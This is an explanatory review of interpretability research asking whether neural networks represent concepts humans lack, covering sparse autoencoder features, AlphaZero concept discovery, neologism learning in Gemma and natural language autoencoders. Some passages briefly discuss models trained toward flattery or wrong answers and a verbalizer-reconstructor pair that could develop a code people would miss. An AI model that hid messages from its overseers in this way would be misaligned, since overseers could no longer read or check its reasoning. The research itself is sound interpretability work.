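Singh and colleagues also applied their method to brain recordings from three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. The average score was 1.27 standard deviations for 1,000 voxels of brain tissue and 1.77 for directions in BERT. Singh and colleagues found that the voxels scored slightly below BERT's early layers and slightly above its final ones, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the voxel scores as much lower than those of the early layers.

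Scanner noise could lower the voxel scores only indirectly, because the researchers scored a fitted model of each voxel instead of scanning people as they read the new text. Each model predicts its voxel's response from the text and always gives the same output for the same input. A noisy recording can still produce a poor fit, so the researchers chose voxels whose responses the models predicted well. The fitted models also rely on a language model's representation of the text, so some of what the method failed to describe may come from the language model rather than from the brain.

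Parts of the human brain score about the same as BERT's final layers, and their descriptions are often ordinary, such as "food preparation" and "physical injury or pain". A brain may draw distinctions that its owner can't put into words, and a low voxel score might sometimes reflect one. But then the low score would be a sign of something hard to put into words, which needn't be alien to humans.

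### Which features still fail?

Layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B was the hardest layer to describe in He and colleagues' comparison. They also ran an easier test, which a description passed if texts written to activate the feature activated it more, on average, than texts written not to. SAEExplainer's descriptions passed for only 51% of the layer's features. The features' effects on output were no easier to describe. A judge used the descriptions to pick which of three sets of generated texts came from amplifying a feature. It picked correctly 33% to 40% of the time, depending on the explainer, compared with 33% for guessing.

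He and colleagues suspect that features in middle layers are inherently harder to put into words, since scores also dipped in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because generative accuracy was twice as high at layer 10 of the larger model. Alien concepts could produce these failures, but so could arbitrary directions that happened to be useful to the autoencoder. A feature that needs several paragraphs of context would also fail the generative test, however good its description, because the test uses single sentences.

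In Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy reached only 0.23 at layer 11 and 0.28 at layer 23 even with experiments, but the same descriptions had predictive accuracies of 0.65 and 0.67. The descriptions predicted fairly well which tokens in existing texts activate the features, so these features are, on average, far from inexplicable. The descriptions may be too broad, as "negative contractions" was for the "can't" feature. But an alien concept that overlaps with a familiar one could produce the same pair of scores.

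## What direct evidence is there of concepts that humans lack?

Some researchers have looked for unfamiliar concepts directly instead of inferring them from low scores. A convincing case must show that the model uses a stable distinction that people didn't already have. A study of a chess program comes closest to showing this.

### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any human. This makes it a more likely place to find alien concepts than a language model trained on human text. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a tree search, which explores where those moves lead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations.

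Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts that humans did not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal state that helps explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another, and they searched for such directions without human labels:

1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker.
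2. They took the line of play that the search preferred and some lines that it rated as worse, and recorded the network's internal state after each move.
3. They solved for the sparsest direction along which the preferred line never falls below the worse ones.

For one preferred line and one worse line, the third step is

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

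where $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the internal states after move $t$ of the preferred and worse lines, and $T$ is the length of the line. (A vector of zeros satisfies these constraints, so a working version has to exclude it.) If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

A direction found like this might represent a concept people already know, or it might fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether the concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. It improved faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

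The other filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues extracted one set of basis directions from the network's states on human games and another from its states on AlphaZero's games, then compared how well each set could rebuild the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

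Here $\mathbf{u}_i^{h}$ are the directions from human games and $\mathbf{u}_i^{a}$ are those from AlphaZero's. A concept passed this filter only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better than the human ones for every number of directions $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty test compares games, so a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass it. The test may also be somewhat lenient, because the concepts came from AlphaZero's games and we might expect directions from those games to fit the concepts better. The teachability filter removes anything that another network can't learn from examples, which may include some of the concepts people would find hardest to grasp.

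### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each grandmaster solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

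| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Across the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

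The study is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted them to consider stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although the researchers think players this strong are less susceptible to such priming. The study included a comparison condition with random positions for the student network but not for the grandmasters, so it can't separate learning from priming.

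In a puzzle on one of the concepts, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

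Players already knew the parts of this plan, and Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero combined them in a new way. The concept may not be alien by Pierucci and colleagues' standard, which excludes new combinations of familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues also admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common to AlphaZero. The direction does pick out new positions where the student network's training helps, so it seems stable, and it separates plans that the search prefers from plans that it rejects. That is fairly good evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept, though a more direct test would be to remove the direction and see whether AlphaZero's choice changed.

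If "alien" means unnamed, this is good evidence that a neural network can have alien concepts. People couldn't readily recognise these patterns but could apparently learn some of them from examples. The study doesn't support the claim that some concepts are impossible for humans to grasp, since its successes are cases where people learned. It also suggests that an unfamiliar concept could get a low explanation score. Schut and colleagues found their concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying, and described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A scorer given that phrase would probably have trouble predicting when the concept's direction is active.

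### Teaching a language model a new word

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can be asked what a concept means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training examples were requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, followed by answers that had some property, such as being one sentence long. The training also used the model's ordinary answers as examples of what to avoid.

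They then asked the model a dozen questions about what the new word meant. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed its replies into one description. To check the description, Hewitt and colleagues put it into the prompt in place of the new word, which they call plug-in evaluation. They also tried single words that the model had offered as synonyms. In each case they measured how much of the gap the replacement closed between the model's ordinary behavior and the training examples:

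$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{ordinary}}}{x_{\text{examples}} - x_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

| What the word stood for | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
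| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the model's descriptions of the new words did nearly as well as the words themselves, although nobody had trained the model to describe them. The large exception is "like". The new word made the model use "like" as often as the examples did, but the description closed only about a third of the gap. A person could state this concept in five words, so the model's failure to describe it isn't evidence that the concept is alien. Like the explainers in the last section, a model can miss a simple pattern, even one it has just learned to follow.

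These experiments meet two of the conditions. The new words work on questions outside the training set, and they change what the model writes. But people chose nearly all the concepts in advance, so the experiments couldn't reveal one that people lacked.

In a further experiment, one new word comes closer to naming a distinction that a machine makes. Its training examples were answers that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this property in a sentence, but they can't tell which of two answers is more probable to the model by reading them. After training, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. Length may explain part of this, because 63% of the answers were also short. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the model wasn't simply writing less, since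 only 4% of answers were short when the prompt asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers.

This property is at most alien in being too unwieldy to apply without a computer. Gemma could also be following several familiar habits that Gemini happens to favor. To find out whether it is, researchers would need an accurate description of what Gemma learned. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has worked out when self-description succeeds, and raises the possibility that self-description works less well for patterns that depend less on particular words.

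### Words with unexpected effects

In an informal experiment with single-sentence answers, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the suggestion had looked like a mistake. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma wrote little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

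Few people would predict that the word "lack" makes a model brief, but brevity is a familiar concept, and only its link to the word is strange. Both models come from Google, so common training data or methods could explain why they share that link. By the formula above, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap in Gemma, while "statement", a more natural word that the model also suggested, closed 86%.

Some of the other odd synonyms may be left over from the training procedure. Hewitt and colleagues started each new word with the numbers for an existing word, and they used "single" as the starting point for both the flattery word and the word for frequent use of "like". The model's synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled" for the first and "solitary" and "lone" for the second, so both new words may have kept some of the meaning of "single".

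A synonym that works can also have a small effect. Asking for a "tiny" answer closed 24% of the gap towards wrong answers, raising the score from 1.3 to about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of wrongness. It would help to know how much an arbitrary word changes the answers. "Record", which the model suggested for single-sentence answers, had no effect on their length, so not every unusual request makes the model brief.

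Hewitt and colleagues mention a related finding by Cloud and others that sequences with no apparent meaning to people can pass concepts between models of the same family. Here too, a strange signal can carry an ordinary concept. Researchers looking for alien concepts therefore have to establish both that people can't read a signal and what it does to the model.

### Translating whole internal states into English

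Natural language autoencoders test how much of an internal state survives translation into English by one model, the verbalizer, and back by another, the reconstructor. Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the original state and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ for the rebuilt one, both rescaled to the same length. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which credits the method to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, gives the reward for a description as

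$$r = -\mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{z}, \hat{\mathbf{z}}) = -2\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{z},\hat{\mathbf{z}})\big)$$

The reward is 0 if the rebuilt state points in the same direction as the original and −2 if the two are at right angles. Unlike an explanation score for a single feature, the reward covers everything that affects the state's direction, including anything for which researchers haven't found a feature.

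A version of the natural language autoencoder described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reads the states at 12 consecutive tokens and describes the last state. Its reconstructions account for about 80% of the variance in the original states. This is weak evidence that English can express most of what is in the model, because the descriptions quote an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, accounted for 64%.

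Much of the 80% could therefore come from copying the input, which doesn't show how the model processed it. The descriptions leave 20% of the variance unexplained, compared with 36% for the text alone, a reduction of a little under half. The researchers don't currently consider the copying a major problem, because this version did no worse overall on their other evaluations.

The remaining 20% doesn't measure alien content either, because a short text can't give the exact value of every quantity in the state, and the reconstructor makes its own mistakes. If the state records that a line is 46 characters long and the description gives it as "about forty", part of the error comes from imprecision about a quantity humans understand. Variance also depends on how strongly the model represents something. If two perpendicular directions vary independently and one varies ten times as widely, it contributes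 a hundred times the variance, even if the other matters more to the output.

Conversely, the 80% could contain something alien. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code in which English words convey something that people would miss, much as "lack" conveyed brevity. Šekrst and Geld explain that training penalizes text that drifts too far from what a language model would normally write, which discourages such codes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that the translation respects word analogies, which suggests that the words keep at least some of their usual relations. Neither the penalty nor this finding guarantees that a description means the same thing to people as it does to the reconstructor.

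### Which representations can a model put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approached the question from the model's output. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

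The fraction measures how a small change to the internal state at token $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later token $t'$. It is averaged over 1,000 prompts to capture the model's general tendency to output a word, rather than the word's role in one context. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's last step, which turns a state into a score for each token, gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. A state's J-space component is the part that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce.

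In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. The same study gives a strong reason not to conclude that at least 90% of what goes on in the model has no words. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the model's state when they asked it about named concepts, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. A median of only 6–7% of the variance for these named concepts lay in the J-space. If about 93% of the representation of a familiar concept lies outside the J-space, we would expect a similar share for the model as a whole even if it had no alien concepts.

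The small J-space component has a large effect on the model's output. In one experiment, the model selected an item from a category such as sports. Before the model named the item, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the item's representation for that of another. Swapping only the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything outside the J-space did so in only 5%, although both changes were the same size. The share of variance is therefore a poor guide to how much of the content the model can report.

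In another experiment, the model used an ordinary concept without making it available for report. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued one of them, it started a new line at about the right place, so it must have been tracking the length. But no numbers appeared among the strongest J-space readings, and replacing any values in the forties with values in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, numbers appeared among those readings at 20 positions in the text, and the same replacement changed the answer to 65. The results were similar across 11 passages.

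The number of characters in a line is a very familiar concept. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features and found that the many features outside it mostly track syntax and similar routine details. People have comparable processes. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that the brain adjusts our posture without our being aware of it.

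The method is also limited because it assigns directions only to single tokens in the vocabulary, so it can miss familiar concepts that take several words and cannot label a concept that has no words. An alien concept would have to lie outside the J-space or appear as a mixture of familiar words. The study identifies stable content that the model uses without reporting it, but people understand all of its examples.

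### Has anyone found one in a language model?

No published search seems to have found a stable language-model feature that the model uses and that represents a distinction people lacked. The word trained on Gemini's probabilities is perhaps the closest, but people specified it rather than finding it as a feature inside the model. Some unexplained dense features affect the output, but nobody has shown that they represent concepts at all.

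This is only weak evidence that such features don't exist, because none of the language-model studies tested for them well. Hewitt and colleagues started mostly from human concepts, Gurnee and colleagues started from the vocabulary, and natural language autoencoders put everything into English. Schut and colleagues' search was better suited to finding something new, but it relied on advantages that chess provides. AlphaZero's search ranks its own plans, grandmaster games record how people play, and puzzles have answers that can be checked. A language model trained on human text has no equally clear boundary between what it learned from people and what it developed on its own, so showing that one of its concepts is new is much harder.

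## Which experiments could tell the causes apart?

Direct searches for alien concepts can miss them, but researchers can also start from a low-scoring feature and rule out other causes of the low score one at a time. The table shows the results expected from each cause in eight tests, with the least resource-intensive tests on the left. The odd-one-out and similar-texts tests don't use a description of the feature. In the first, a judge looks for the one text in a group that doesn't activate the feature. In the second, a language model writes new texts that resemble the activating ones.

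| Cause of the low score | More texts | Better explainer | Odd one out | Similar texts | Splitting | Steering | Retraining | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| measurement error | score rises | little change | people pass | activate it | no gain | specific effect | recurs | people learn |
| nothing represented | stays low | stays low | all fail | seldom activate it | no clear parts | like a random direction | seldom recurs | people fail |
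| dense or output role | stays low | rises if shown outputs | most fail | hard to interpret | no gain | specific effect | direction may shift | people learn from outputs |
| mixture or combination | stays low | rises with length | partial pass | activate it | familiar parts | several effects | parts may recur | people learn a list |
| weak explainer | stays low | score rises | people pass | activate it | no gain | specific effect | recurs | people learn |
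| alien concept | stays low | stays low | people fail, models may pass | may activate it | no familiar parts | specific effect | recurs | depends on the meaning of "alien" |

These are typical results, and a feature can have several problems at once. An alien concept and a familiar concept that the explainer missed look much the same in five of the eight columns. Only a better explainer, the odd-one-out test and teaching can separate them, but in all three the evidence for an alien concept is a failure to find a pattern.

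### Rescoring and better explainers

Rescoring a description requires only more text. A score from one sample of texts can easily be misleading, so the retest should use a few hundred new texts from several sources. If the score rises to an ordinary level, measurement error was the main cause. The retest should also include texts that fit the description, as in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, because random texts rarely reveal that a description is too broad.

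The next step is to change the explainer while keeping the scorer and the texts the same. The new explainer should get what the old one lacked, such as longer excerpts, the tokens the feature promotes, room for a longer answer, and the chance to test its own hypotheses, as GPT-5 did in *SAGE*.

Researchers can also skip the explainer and compare the feature with concepts people have already labelled. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they looked for the single feature of Gemma 2 9B that best separated the two answers. In a task about Italy, one feature had an AUC of 0.989, meaning it ranked a random Italian example above a random non-Italian one about 99% of the time. GPT-4o had described this feature as "names of researchers and scientific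 authors". A scorer using that description would probably have done badly, even though the concept is familiar.

A match on one set of texts can mislead too. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated them into French, because it doesn't activate on the French phrase. Another feature, described as strings of numbers, picked out headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, which is probably an accident of the dataset. Matches therefore need to be checked on texts from other sources. The lack of a match means little, since 113 tasks cover very few of the concepts people have.

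### Finding the odd one out

A feature might be easy to recognise and still hard to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, designed a test for this:

1. They ranked a feature's activating texts by strength and took four from the same tenth of the ranking. Each text had 32 tokens, with the activating ones marked.
2. They added an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one, and marked about as many of its tokens at random.
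3. A judge saw the five texts and had to pick the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Two researchers tested 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model, and acted as the human judges themselves. For most features, they saw 10 to 20 groups of texts. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

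Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same test closely tracked theirs (rank correlation 0.85). A much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time, so here too a failure can be due to the judge. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes less compute, which uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers and checks whether the activating texts lie close together. They suspect that this method makes features look less interpretable than they are, partly because the small model's output depends little on which tokens activate the feature.

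The table shows how closely each score followed success in finding the intruder, as a correlation across the 56 features:

| Score | People finding the intruder | Language model finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| closeness of the texts | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.50 means detection scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in how well people recognised the features. With 56 features, the true correlation could be from about 0.27 to 0.67, and the small number of trials per feature probably lowered the measured value. Even so, some features that people recognise must have fairly low detection scores. Paulo and Belrose didn't test low-scoring features separately. Doing so would be the most useful next step for this question.

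The test can also reveal features that respond to a mixture of concepts. Suppose a feature responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and a judge can tell which texts share a concept but knows nothing else about the feature. If three of the four activating texts share one concept, the fourth looks as odd as the intruder, and the judge has to guess between them. Averaged over all the ways the four texts can split between the two concepts, the judge would be right 75% of the time. With five concepts, this drops to about 40%. A judge who sees many groups of texts could do better by remembering which concepts recur.

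People can pass this test without knowing exactly which texts the concept covers. If four texts contain "don't stop" and the intruder is about gardening, they can find the intruder without noticing that the negation matters. A harder version would use an intruder that contains "stop" without a negation.

If language models shared a concept that people lack, a model might find the intruder where people could not. In this study people mostly did better than Claude, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that models aren't picking up convoluted patterns that people miss. But the sample was only 56 features. If 1% of features represented concepts that people lack, a sample of that size would have a 57% chance of including none of them.

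### Similar texts and splitting

In the sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues, a language model sees only examples of texts that activate a feature and has to write new ones, which is harder than recognising them. If the model succeeds, people can try to tell its texts from near misses on the same topics. If they can tell them apart, they probably have the concept or can easily learn it. If they can't, the feature is a better candidate for an alien concept, although the model may have copied a detail that people overlooked. The test works poorly for dense features, which activate on almost any text.

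Researchers can test whether a feature is a mixture by sorting its activating texts into groups, describing each group separately and joining the descriptions with "or". If the feature is a mixture, the joined description should score much higher on fresh texts than a single description does. Sorting by activation strength may also help, because the meaning can change with strength. When Paulo and Belrose showed Llama 3.1 70B four strong activations and one very weak one, the model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If most features were either on or off and had one meaning, it should have been right about 20% of the time.

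More parts also make it easier to fit almost anything. In an example from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, researchers fitted weighted combinations of neurons to GPT-4's descriptions. With one neuron, the average F1 score was 0.60 for the neuron GPT-4 had described and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, it was 0.73 for those with the most relevant descriptions and 0.69 for random ones. Researchers who split a low-scoring feature into 16 parts should therefore split some random directions in the same way and compare the gains.

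### Steering against random directions

Almost any large change to a model's internal state changes its output, so Pierucci and colleagues propose comparing the feature with random directions matched to it. If $m$ random directions are tried and $b$ of them have at least as large an effect as the feature, the probability that a random direction would rank as high as the feature is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

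If none of 99 random directions matches the feature's effect, $p$ is 0.01.

The effect could be something nobody would normally measure. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a representation that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter "a". A researcher who checked 1,000 such outcomes would expect about 10 to reach $p = 0.01$ by chance. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the outcome on one set of data and testing it on another.

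Random directions may be too weak a baseline, because a model may hardly use most of them. Other features that activate about as often and as strongly would be a fairer comparison. A feature that does no better than these probably represents nothing that matters much to the model, even if it has a good description. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others with artificial languages, in which some features followed recognisable properties of the text but had little effect on the model's computation.

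Steering can also show that a feature's role is to shape the model's output, if its effect is easy to describe but the texts that activate it are not. Steering can't show whether the concept is familiar or alien to humans, since a model could use either kind.

### Does the feature come back after retraining?

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different features. If a feature appears in only one run, it may be an arbitrary direction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions led to the same pairing and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and directions at right angles have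 0.)

By this standard, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in more runs had higher detection scores on average. But a feature that doesn't recur can still have a clear meaning. One such feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865, although its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

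*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a more detailed picture, based on 96 autoencoders for GPT-2. The researchers estimated each feature's chance of recurring as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{\text{number of other runs}}$$

A match needed a similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions only. The average chance was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Most recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The shares also depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

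| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | Recur in at most 5% of runs | Recur in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

Because so few features have an intermediate chance of recurring, five retrainings are enough to separate those that nearly always recur from those that rarely do. A feature with a 95% chance of recurring in each run has a 99.9% chance of appearing in at least three of the five. For a feature with a 5% chance per run, that probability is about 0.1%.

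The runs also need enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features matched closely after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although the smaller runs reconstructed the model's states nearly as well. More training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 study, the share of features that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

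Retraining can help identify arbitrary directions that explanation scores miss. In a version of GPT-2 with random weights, features could still get high detection scores, but the share that recurred reliably across training runs fell sharply. A low-scoring feature that recurs in every run is therefore unlikely to be an arbitrary direction.

A feature's failure to recur across runs is harder to interpret, because the unstable features of different runs lay in similar subspaces. Each run may have divided the same region along different axes. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring.

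Pierucci and colleagues mention a real model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. One feature in the plane of that circle might respond mostly to Tuesday and a little to Monday and Wednesday, and after retraining its replacement might respond more to Thursday. The plane as a whole would have a simple description even though neither feature would. Researchers should therefore study the subspace around an unstable feature before concluding that it represents nothing.

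Unstable features don't look especially alien either. In the GPT-2 study, 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

Researchers can also look for the feature in a different language model. If it appears there, the first model's peculiarities can't fully explain it. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that people lack. They also mention an opposing hypothesis, that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain.

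### Testing the xeno-interpretability criteria

Pierucci and colleagues set three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation: researchers can find it reliably, changing it affects the model, and descriptions of it are weak or unstable. They consider a candidate stronger if, for example, different methods recover related structures or its geometry survives controlled changes to the input.

A sparse autoencoder feature very easily meets the first criterion if the autoencoder stays the same, because the feature's direction is fixed and researchers can measure it on any text. The criterion is useful only if the feature must also reappear after retraining or a change of method.

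Whether descriptions of a feature are weak or unstable depends on how hard people have tried to describe it. Suppose an explainer has a 20% chance of finding the right description on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails every time is 33% over five attempts, but only 0.4% over 25. Real attempts aren't independent, because if a feature's role is to affect the model's output, an explainer that never sees that effect will keep missing the role.

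A human concept can meet all three criteria if its description is long or concerns what the feature does rather than what activates it. The "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9B probably would have met them before Paulo, Mallen and colleagues looked at its output. The criteria are therefore reasonable for choosing features to study further, but meeting them is not strong evidence that a concept is alien.

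Researchers could build artificial features with known but complicated meanings and measure how often these ordinary concepts meet all three criteria. If 3% of them did, and 1 in 1,000 real features were alien and always met the criteria, only about 3% of the real features that met the criteria would be alien. This assumes that the other real features would meet the criteria as often as the artificial ones.

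### One invented feature, tested step by step

Suppose the automated explanation of a language model feature gets a detection score of 0.55 on 20 texts. The feature activates on 0.2% of tokens, in recipes, contracts, chess commentary and code comments. The feature and the results below are invented.

| Test | Invented result | Causes that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 400 fresh texts | score of 0.56 | nothing represented, output role, mixture or combination, weak explainer, alien concept |
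| better explainer, 25 long descriptions | best score of 0.62 on fresh texts | the same five |
| odd one out, 100 groups | people right 35% of the time, a language model 70% | the same five |
| similar texts | 60% activate it, compared with 5% of other texts on the same topics | the same five |
| splitting into up to 10 groups | score of 0.63, no better than for random directions | nothing represented, output role, large combination, weak explainer, alien concept |
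| steering | larger effect than any of 99 random directions, with no simple description | nothing represented, large combination, weak explainer, alien concept |
| five retrainings | recurs in all five | large combination, weak explainer, alien concept |
| teaching from 60 labelled texts | accuracy on new texts rises from 52% to 78%, compared with 50% to 53% for a random direction | weak explainer, alien in the sense of unnamed |

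The standard error on 400 texts is only about 0.025, so the low score was not bad luck. The feature activates so rarely that a dense role was always unlikely, and only an output role had to be ruled out. The feature probably represents something, because the language model succeeded with the odd one out and the similar texts. But features of random networks can also follow patterns in text, so it remains possible that the feature represents nothing until steering and retraining have both given evidence against this.

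After seven tests, the feature would meet all three of Pierucci and colleagues' criteria, but three causes would still be possible, and two of them involve only human concepts. If people can then learn to recognize the feature from 60 texts, it is unlikely to be a large combination of conditions, since people could hardly learn hundreds of conditions from so few examples. Their success would also count against a concept that humans can't grasp, though they might have learned only a familiar concept that overlaps with the feature's.

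### An unstated concept or a missing one?

The two remaining explanations of the invented feature are the hardest pair to tell apart. People may already have had the concept without anyone having stated it, or they may have lacked it and learned it during the experiment.

People can start near 50% even if they already have the concept, because at first they don't know what they are looking for. Someone who knows what prime numbers are would still have to guess until they realised that the labels followed primes. How each person improves is more informative than their starting score. A sudden jump suggests that the person found a concept they already had, and a slow climb suggests that they were building a new one. Researchers would need to look at each person separately, since many sudden jumps at different times produce a smooth average.

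Asking the learners to describe what they learned could settle some cases. If a scorer does well with their description, the original explainer missed it. If the learners can sort the texts but can't explain how, the concept may still be one that humans already had. For example, English speakers said "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball" long before anyone wrote down the rule, and most of them still couldn't state it.

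Researchers could therefore look for signs of the distinction in people's behavior before the experiment. For example, people may have read the two kinds of text at different speeds or translated them differently. If so, the distinction is already a human one. If not, the case for a missing concept is stronger, but people might still make the distinction in a way that nobody measured.

An experiment that tries to teach people the concept needs a control group that studies examples of something else. Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero had no such group for its grandmasters. With a control group, success on new examples is good evidence that people can learn the concept, or something close to it, but it can't show whether they had it before the teaching.

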